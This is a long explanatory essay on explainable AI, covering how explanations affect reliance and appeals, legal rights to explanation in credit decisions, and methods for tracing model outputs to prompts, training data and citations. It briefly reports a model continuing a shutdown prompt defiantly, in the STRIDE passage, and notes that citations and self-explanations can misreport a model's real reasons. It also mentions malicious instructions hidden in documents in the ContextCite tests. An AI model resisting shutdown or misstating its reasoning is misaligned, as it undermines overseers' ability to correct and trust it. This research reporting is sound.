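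Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation according to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the AI explained only its own answer, and when it was low, it also gave reasons for the alternative. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but doubting its answer did not always help them find the right one, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Earlier studies had better results, according to He and colleagues. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with *cognitive forcing*, which means designing the task so that people have to think about the AI's advice before accepting it. Chiang and Yin reduced it with a tutorial on the AI's limitations.

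Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, in which attempts to improve reliance on AI had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so it is hard to know which methods would work for an experienced loan officer. A lender would have to test them on its own staff, using some applications for which it knows the AI's advice is wrong.

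### An explained court ruling

People on the receiving end of a decision also have to judge whether to trust it, and they act on that judgement by accepting the decision or appealing. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these average ratings on seven-point scales:

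| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Explanations made people feel that the process was fairer, and feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explaining a decision shows that the court respects people's need to understand it.

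Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose such cases, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, half of those 100 would appeal, and so would half of the other 900.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 900 sound rulings | 450 | 360 | 270 |
| Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | 50 | 40 | 70 |
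| All appeals | 500 | 400 | 340 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. The persuasive one prevents 90 pointless appeals, but 10 more people leave a wrong ruling unchallenged. The useful one prevents 180 and leads 20 more people to challenge a wrong ruling. The average ratings from Dublin are compatible with either pattern. They also come from people who were only imagining a case, with no lawyer to consult and nothing at stake.

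There are reasons to want people to keep appealing AI rulings. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes a study by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, which found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", sometimes to a striking degree. Someone who lost because the AI found the other side's argument more persuasive has good grounds for an appeal, and a reassuring account of how the AI works might hide those grounds. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on the right to an explanation of judicial AI, argues that contesting a ruling helps correct errors and is also a way of respecting a litigant's dignity. On that view, a court that explains its rulings to make people feel respected shows them less respect than they think if its explanations discourage justified appeals.

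Evidence from real cases would be more informative, but the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI had affected people whose cases it helped to handle in the UK justice system. A better experiment could put a mistake in half of the imaginary rulings and test whether explanations discourage appeals only against the rulings without mistakes.

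## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

Someone who decides to appeal also needs grounds. EU law gives people information about automated decisions partly so that they can find such grounds, and Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations for the same purpose.

An explanation can help a person seek recourse or contest a decision. *Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a different decision next time, accepting that the first was correct. *Contestability* is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. A refused loan applicant who looks for a better-paid job is seeking recourse, while one whose record wrongly shows a missed payment wants to contest the decision.

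### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, so scholars have long disagreed about whether one exists (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

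Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the agency could have replied that it made no decision, and the lender could have replied that it did not know how the score worked.

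The second judgment, from February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract because of a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

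Górski describes earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weight of each factor. In the loan example, the flag lowers scores only for people who have missed a payment. If one in ten people in flagged areas has missed one, the applicant might learn that the flag lowers scores there by 2 points on average, but not that it lowered theirs by 20. The 2025 judgment seems to require more, because it concerns how a company used one person's data to reach one result.

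The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a more specific right for loans. They can ask for a clear explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review. Górski notes that the right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result.

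Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on many systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring.

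It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. In July 2026, an amending regulation postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. On a literal reading, it has therefore applied since then. A company could object that the rules defining a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

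The postponed sections also contain the duties to keep logs and to tell people when a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them. A rejected job applicant may therefore not know to ask for an explanation, even if they have a right to one.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders must give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders could not use algorithms too complex to yield specific reasons. It withdrew this guidance in 2025, but lenders must still give reasons because a statute and a regulation require it.

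Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that this duty does little to help applicants challenge a decision. Someone who learns that their debt-to-income ratio was too high cannot confirm that the lender calculated it correctly, or find out whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the decision.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out precisely what challenging a decision requires. It distinguishes the decision a lender makes from two kinds of correct decision. Suppose the lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

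| | Formula for approval | What it depends on | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct decision | y = 1 | Whether the applicant would in fact repay | Would repay: approve |
| Epistemically correct decision | p(x) > τ | How many people with the same true characteristics repay | 85%: approve |
| Actual decision | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate from the recorded characteristics | 70%: refuse |

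τ is the 80% threshold, x stands for the applicant's true characteristics and x̃ for the recorded ones. The refusal is both epistemically and normatively wrong. If only 60% of people like this applicant repaid, the refusal would be epistemically correct but still normatively wrong, because this person would have repaid. The definitions measure a decision only against the lender's own aims, so a "normatively correct" decision can still be morally wrong. Using the lender's aims is useful because most disputes never reach a court and an applicant has to persuade the lender.

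Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what an applicant can prove with a standard explanation. A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation that someone with the same income and payment record, but an unflagged postcode, would have got the loan. If two such similar people should get the same decision, as the applicant might argue, it follows only that the lender is wrong about at least one of them, and the mistake might be approving the other person.

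LIME, which estimates how each input affects the score in cases like the applicant's, gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. This implausible result may mean that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applicants. But if all of those applicants score far below the approval threshold, every refusal could still be correct.

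In both cases, the explanation shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is not enough to overturn a particular decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for anchors, which are explanations that state sufficient conditions for the decision.

Their argument deliberately leaves out ethical objections. If the lender is forbidden to use postcodes, an applicant can object to the flag without showing that they would repay. Huang and Grote think a counterfactual can be enough by itself to challenge a decision, for example if it shows that an employer's model would have selected a rejected applicant for interview had they been white. The claim that explanations show errors only in nearby cases is therefore convincing for inaccurate predictions, but not for decisions made for forbidden reasons.

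### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse its decision by its own standards.

**Equally good models can lead to different decisions.** In defending interpretable models, Rudin pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose the lender derives its penalties from past loans, and repeats the process 100 times with different random choices. In 40 of the resulting models, the postcode flag deducts at most 5 points, so the applicant scores at least 20 and gets the loan. Using any of the other 60, the lender refuses the loan.

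If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 60 of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if refusal is, 40 are. The chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong is therefore at least 40%. In general,

chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each applicant how much the models' results for that applicant differ. The lender should choose the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, so that it cannot select models whose results happen to match.

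The lower bound can never exceed 50%, so disagreement between models cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Approved applicants have no reason to complain, and if the lender reversed every refusal on which its models disagreed but kept every approval, it would in effect lower its threshold. Disagreement seems a good reason for a person to review the application again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal automatically. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is correct either, because all 100 models could have learned the same mistake from the same data.

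**The data are wrong.** If a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake, correcting the record removes the 15-point deduction for the payment and the 20-point deduction for the postcode flag, which applies only to people who have missed a payment. The score rises from 5 to 40, and the lender cannot defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Proving an income of €45,000 instead of €40,000 would give a score of only 10, which is too low to change the decision. Applicants therefore need to see their data and to run the model again with corrected values.

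**The lender overlooked evidence.** The loan formula ignores rent payments. Suppose 70% of people with the applicant's income, payment record and postcode repay. Half of them have paid their rent on time for ten years. In that half, 90% repay, compared with 50% in the other half. An applicant who proves they have this rent history therefore has a 90% chance of repaying, which is above the 80% threshold, although the refusal was correct on the evidence the lender had. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

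In practice, the lender probably has no figures for rent, so the applicant has to argue that it matters. The proof also assumes that the lender has the extra evidence about everyone, but real applicants will send only what helps them. Once many people with good rent histories send their records, an applicant who sends nothing looks more like the 50% group, which hurts people who paid their rent but have no paperwork.

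Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to give one's point of view could cover submitting rent records, and the right to "meaningful information" could cover rerunning the model with other values and learning about disagreement between models. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives some support to rerunning the model, because it accepts information about how different data would have changed the result. A right to learn about other models the lender could have used is more speculative.

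### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote are fairly pessimistic about how much of this a person could find out from counterfactuals alone, because the counterfactuals that help people contest a decision differ from those that help them do better next time. Advice on recourse has to concern things people can change, such as income, while the most useful evidence of discrimination concerns things they mostly can't, such as race or age.

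There may also be too many counterfactuals to check. A model might still reject an applicant if they were white, or if they were a man, but accept them if they were a white man. With three such traits there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Other errors take special knowledge to spot. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not predict this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of it causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He has to know all of this to use the counterfactual.

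Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model, with help from a case worker. The limit is needed because unrestricted queries could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. For clerical errors, they recommend asking people to check their records.

Stewart develops a similar proposal in much more detail, as part of a set of *evidentiary rights*. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60 gives a 58-year-old called Maria a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer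 has to justify the difference.

A change that reverses the outcome isn't always suspicious. The refused loan applicant would be approved with an unflagged postcode, but also with a clean payment record, and a lender can reasonably take missed payments into account. Stewart proposes that regulators list changes that should make no difference, such as a different name. The applicant and the lender disagree about whether postcodes belong on the list, but the test would at least make the lender defend the flag. Companies might also make their systems behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

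As evidence that access matters, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In 120 of them there was an outcome:

| Access to evidence about the system | Successful challenges |
|---|---|
| Full | 45 of 51 (88%) |
| Partial | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| None | 1 of 11 (9%) |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which US law shields from liability for what users post. Among cases with access, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no access, and all four failed.

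Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes, since lawyers take on cases they can prove and judges may grant access to stronger claims. The coding makes this problem worse because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and none if their claims stayed general. Strong cases would therefore tend to count as having access, whatever the company had disclosed. The figures are consistent with people needing evidence to win, but we cannot tell from them how many more would win if everyone had a right to that evidence.

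### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks the law should instead entitle consumers to reasons why a result is right, based on the facts of the case, the law and the contract. Technical explanations describe only how a system arrived at the result. A judge who relies on an expert's report must still justify the ruling, and a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to justify its decision. Górski would read "explanation" in the Consumer Credit Directive broadly enough to include such a justification.

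An applicant can argue with a justification. If the lender writes that recent missed payments make default too likely, the applicant can show that they made the payments or missed them because of a bank error. But it is hard to rebut a Shapley value such as "postcode: −10", which is the postcode's share of the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score.

A justification can leave out the real reason for a decision. Górski compares lenders to judges, whose published reasons may differ from the intuitions or biases that moved them. The comparison supports the critics as much as it supports Górski, because a lender could justify the refusal by the missed payment alone, leaving the applicant unaware that the postcode flag was decisive.

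A lender that had to stand by its justification would take more of a risk, because if the applicant refuted it, the lender would have to approve the loan and could not give a new reason. Without such a rule, justifying a decision could become a matter of writing a plausible letter. This matters more now that language models can write these letters, a use that Górski considers promising if a layer of expert rules supports the model.

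### True reasons that do not help

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how well language models explain refusals. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the US. The rules exclude anyone who has net assets above $100,000 or owns a suitable home. The family is ineligible on both grounds, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again.

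The explanation is true and faithful to the rules, but it gives no recourse. For that, it must mention at least one changeable fact from *every* independent reason for the refusal. The same can happen with the loan formula. An applicant who earns €40,000, has missed two payments and lives in a flagged postcode scores −10. A letter could truthfully attribute 20 of the lost points to the postcode, but moving house would raise the score only to 10.

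Arunkumar V turned seven sets of real rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, into programs so that a computer could work out exactly which explanations would help. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing just one almost never changed the outcome. Twenty language models then explained refusals using the rules they were given. For refusals with several reasons, the table gives the share of explanations that mentioned enough for the person to get a different decision.

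| Models | Explanations that give recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

The commercial models did worse when there were four or more independent reasons, averaging 84%. Across all models, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason would still have left the person with a refusal.

Checking whether the reasons were true identified useless explanations about as well as guessing. Language models acting as judges rated the reasons in 84–89% of explanations as correct, and these ratings were hardly more informative. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge would rate a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time.

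These figures overstate how often people would succeed, because an explanation counts as giving recourse if *some* change to the facts it mentions would work. Thirteen of the models also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. When Arunkumar V applied exactly the changes these explanations proposed, the request succeeded in only 8–56% of cases, depending on the model. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the results do not show how often real applicants would get useless advice.

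Asking a model to name every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve. This result is in tension with the US commentary's advice that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A shorter list may make a letter easier to read, but an applicant with five independent problems cannot succeed by fixing only four of them.

The same gap affects people who contest a decision. A family that proves the agency, its housing lender, overvalued its assets will still be refused because of the home. In many of the artificial benefit cases with several reasons for refusal, no change the applicant could make would have helped. An honest explanation would make this clear to these applicants, because they can succeed only by showing that the decision was wrong.

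### Explanation as a first step

Defenders of explanations can accept most of this and reply that an explanation is meant to start a challenge, not win it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and require only the first for contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge.

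This is a good defence, especially where the data are wrong. An applicant who reads "you missed a payment" knows immediately whether that is true. Given only a copy of their file, they might overlook one false entry among hundreds, or not realise that it mattered. The similar success rates for good and bad explanations in Stewart's cases do not refute this, because those people had already decided to complain and many had lawyers.

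An explanation helps a person challenge a decision only if they can act on it. Stewart lists what else can be missing: evidence, somewhere to take the complaint, standards for judging it, and a remedy if it succeeds. An explanation can also mislead, if the decision letter gives a true but minor reason and the applicant spends the appeal arguing about it.

Evidence from real complaints could show how much explanations contribute. A lender or ombudsman could randomly assign refused applicants to receive one of these:

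- the main reasons for the refusal;
- a copy of their data, without reasons;
- both the reasons and the data;
- the reasons, the data and a limited number of queries to the model.

All applicants should have the same right to submit new evidence and get a human review. Independent reviewers who do not know what each applicant received would then check the refusals for wrong data, overlooked evidence and forbidden reasons. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that each group got reversed, not the number of complaints.

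If 5% of refusals are wrong, each group would need about 4,000 refused applicants to contain 200 wrong refusals. That would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of wrong refusals that are corrected. The reviewers would have to examine every file, because complaint figures miss applicants who accept a wrong refusal.

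## Tracing generated text and images to prompts, sources and training data

A rejected loan applicant who can query the lender's model can change one entry on the form and see whether the score changes. Generated text is harder to trace to its inputs. Suppose a language model summarises job applications for a recruiter and writes in one summary, "The applicant lacks recent management experience." The recruiter rejects the applicant, who wants to know where that sentence came from.

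The model generated the text one token at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so there was no single decision to explain. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines a local explanation, much as LIME does, for a single predicted token. Once the model had written "lacks", some noun had to follow, so explaining each word in turn would not explain the claim. The wording is also partly accidental, since on another run the model might have written "has not managed anyone lately", which means the same.

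The sentence also has many causes, including the recruiter's instructions, the application, any documents the system retrieved and a vast amount of training text. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue that a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes, so the applicant and the model's developer may need different ones. Because the true causes are usually unknown, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by what they predict. If confusing parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

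### Removing parts of the prompt

*Context attribution* looks for the parts of a prompt that led to a statement. The simplest version deletes one part at a time and measures how much less probable the original statement becomes:

score of part i = log p(statement | whole prompt) − log p(statement | prompt without part i)

The model processes the original statement again, so no new text is needed. Adding the log-probabilities of the statement's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole statement.

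Suppose the application contains three sentences:

- A: "I was on parental leave from January 2025 to February 2026."
- B: "I last managed a team in 2024."
- C: "I speak Portuguese."

| Deleted | Probability of the statement | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | – |
| A | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.02 | 3.69 |

Deleting sentences A and B together has almost four times the summed effect of deleting each one separately, because either sentence can lead to the claim on its own. Deleting one sentence at a time therefore understates the importance of sentences that overlap.

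*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's approach to the sentences of a prompt. It deletes many random combinations of sentences and fits a linear model to the results, using each sentence's weight as its score. The linear model predicts the log-odds of the original statement, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the statement's probability, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A penalty pushes most weights to zero.

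In the example, fitting the linear model to all eight combinations with no penalty gives weights of 3.0 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C. Single deletions would give 1.8, 1.0 and 0 on the same scale. B's weight is higher in the linear model than under single deletions because half of the combinations lack A. The linear model still can't represent the overlap. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that a model that allows for such interactions predicted the effects of deletions 25% better on one reasoning task.

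The penalty saves computation because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one case, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite also predicted the effects of deletions well in more recent tests. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found rank correlations between predicted and actual effects on three datasets of 0.87 to 0.97 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.77 to 0.90 for one with 32 billion.

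They also found a problem with how people read the scores. They trained models on cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions accompanied by six passages, three of them from those documents. Deletion-based scores tended to fall after the training. Four attribution methods were barely better than chance at identifying the passages the model had been trained on (52% at best). Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh, since a low score correctly indicates that the model could have answered without the passage. But the score doesn't show whether the passage is irrelevant or repeats something the model has memorised, so a user who discards it could lose the best evidence for the answer.

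Exact deletion takes one run per part, so scoring every token of a 100,000-token prompt takes 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε is enough to estimate every score to within about ε, however long the prompt. The proof assumes that complicated interactions between parts of the prompt have little effect. Their method needs gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can calculate, and they tested it on a model with one billion parameters.

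ContextCite needs only the probability of a given text, but many commercial services do not provide this. Their users can instead run the prompt many times with and without a particular sentence and count how often the claim appears, in any wording. If 80 of 100 summaries make the claim with sentence A and 55 of 100 make it without, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting claims takes more runs, but it avoids mistaking a change of wording for a change of meaning.

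### Influence functions

Part of the model's tendency to link career breaks with weak experience presumably comes from its training data. *Training-data attribution* estimates how an output would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular example. Retraining the model for every example would be hopelessly expensive, so an *influence function* estimates the effect from the finished model:

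I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the generated text, and the loss L is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian H measures how the training loss curves around the final parameters, and its inverse turns the gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if z were removed from the training data. A high score means that removing z would make the generated text less probable.

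In a model with a single parameter, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 4 would give 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out z would raise the loss on z′ by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Even one gradient is as large as the model, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) says this makes most such methods impractical at that size. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks.

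*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are the right ones. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mention only one half. For facts that only the full model had learned, they examined the ten most influential sentences according to three approximations. On average, at most 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves. Most of the others mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

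Some of these may not be mistakes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also notes that influential passages often do not state the fact in question, although this gap narrows in larger models. Without the removed sentences, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so those sentences were not the models' only source of knowledge. There may be no single document that taught a model a given fact.

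Methods that avoid gradients have improved on this slightly. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) train small add-ons that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, then work out which examples would account for the results. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, STRIDE's predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with measured effects, compared with 0.11 for a leading gradient method. STRIDE took about 10 hours on one graphics processor for 500 test texts, and the gradient method would have taken about 52.

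With correlations this low, striking individual results deserve little weight. When Dagli and colleagues prompted a larger model with "When humans try to shut me down, I will", it continued defiantly. STRIDE traced the response to advice for federal contractors about a US government shutdown. The model may have learned something from that text, but confirming this would require retraining. Such checks took about 5,700 processor-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

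Only someone with both the weights and the training data can use these methods, which for most commercial models means the developer.

### Matching text word for word

It is much cheaper to search the training data for the model's exact words. OLMoTrace, from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, does this for open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
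2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping matches and rank the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens but takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because the system uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. The system can therefore look up a phrase almost as one looks up a word in a dictionary. It needs 40 terabytes of fast storage but no graphics processors.

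In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a short biography of Celine Dion yields matches such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The date and place of birth are in separate matches, so neither confirms the whole statement.

Liu and colleagues stress that a match does not prove that the matching document caused the output. The model could have learned a common phrase from thousands of other documents. A model may also have copied its output even when no match is found. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code was often enough to stop OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, except in very short snippets.

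Anyone can use OLMoTrace on the Allen Institute's website without needing the model's weights. A company that keeps its training data secret could offer the same service, but outsiders cannot build it themselves.

### Citations that support and citations that explain

A system that retrieves documents before answering can cite a passage for each sentence. The reader can then check whether the passage supports the sentence, which takes no computing and no access to the model. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the passage supports the sentence, and *faithful* only if the passage also helped to cause the sentence.

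The summary of the job application could cite sentence B, "I last managed a team in 2024." A recruiter who checked that citation would find it correct, even though the deletions suggest that the parental leave in sentence A had a larger effect.

To test for faithfulness, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into another passage and ran the model again. Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

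*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. This happened for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers cited no more faithfully. The control also showed that one part of the original test was misleading, because it altered passages that the answer already cited for something else and would have cited anyway.

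These percentages don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen the label by matching words, or it may have produced the name from its training and cited the right article anyway. Users who control the documents can learn more by deleting the cited passage and running the system again. If the claim still appears, the model had another basis for it, such as a different passage or its training.

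### Images

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. At each step, the network calculates a weight for each word at each patch of the picture. Averaging these weights over the steps and layers produces a heat map for every word. Raphael Tang and colleagues introduced this method, called DAAM, for the open model Stable Diffusion in 2022. The maps for nouns overlapped fairly well with the objects in the pictures, while adjectives often affected more than the thing they described.

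The maps take little extra computation when generating a picture, but they require access to the network's internal values. They also show only where a word influenced the picture, not why the picture looks as it does. If the prompt is "a doctor beside a bed", the map for "doctor" will probably cover the figure whether it is a man or a woman. Anyone can test whether the generator favours men by running the prompt 200 times and counting how many of the doctors are men.

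Tracing a generated picture to training pictures is as hard as tracing text. Anyone who has the training collection can easily search it for similar pictures, but similarity does not establish influence. Near-copies are clearer evidence, though they seem to be rare. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues targeted 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered only about 100. In 2024, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues made a model "unlearn" a generated picture and looked for the training pictures it then handled worse. This method requires the model's weights and the training pictures. They checked the results by retraining, which is feasible only for fairly small models.

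### Which questions these methods can answer

| Question | Best available evidence | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a personal detail affect this text? | Repeated runs with the detail changed | Anyone who can rerun the same model and prompt |
| Which document misled the model? | Context attribution | Anyone who can obtain probabilities or afford many runs |
| Does the claim have support? | The cited passage | Anyone who can read it |
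| Did the model reproduce someone's work? | Word-for-word matches or near-copies | Whoever can search the training data |
| Whose data deserve payment or blame? | Influence estimates, which are still too weak | Usually only the developer |

The first test is the most useful for the rejected job applicant, but deleting sentence A would leave an unexplained gap of 14 months, which the model might also penalise. The applicant could instead ask the employer to replace "on parental leave" with "travelling" and generate 100 summaries of each version. If the claim about management experience appeared much more often in summaries of the parental leave version, a tribunal would have evidence of discrimination, even if nobody could trace the pattern to its source in the training data.

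## Whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is true

The rejected job applicant could also ask for the model's own explanation. Suppose the recruiter types, "Why did you write that this applicant lacks recent management experience?", and the model replies that the application describes no team after 2024. The reply matches the application but omits the parental leave, even though deleting the sentence about the leave had changed the model's output more than deleting the sentence about the team.

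A *self-explanation* is a language model's own statement of why it gave an output. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, so a chain of thought may have it, but text written after the answer cannot.

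### Whether a model can look beneath its own text

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer cannot report how it produced that answer. The model generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters or the internal values behind the answer, and the model cannot consult these as it writes. This is true even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are about.

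The argument shows that a model's account of its own reasoning has no special authority, but the account may still be true. A loan officer who has worked with a colleague for years may know why the colleague refused an application without seeing inside the colleague's brain. Similarly, a model could have learned what tends to affect its answers, but we need experiments to find out whether it has.

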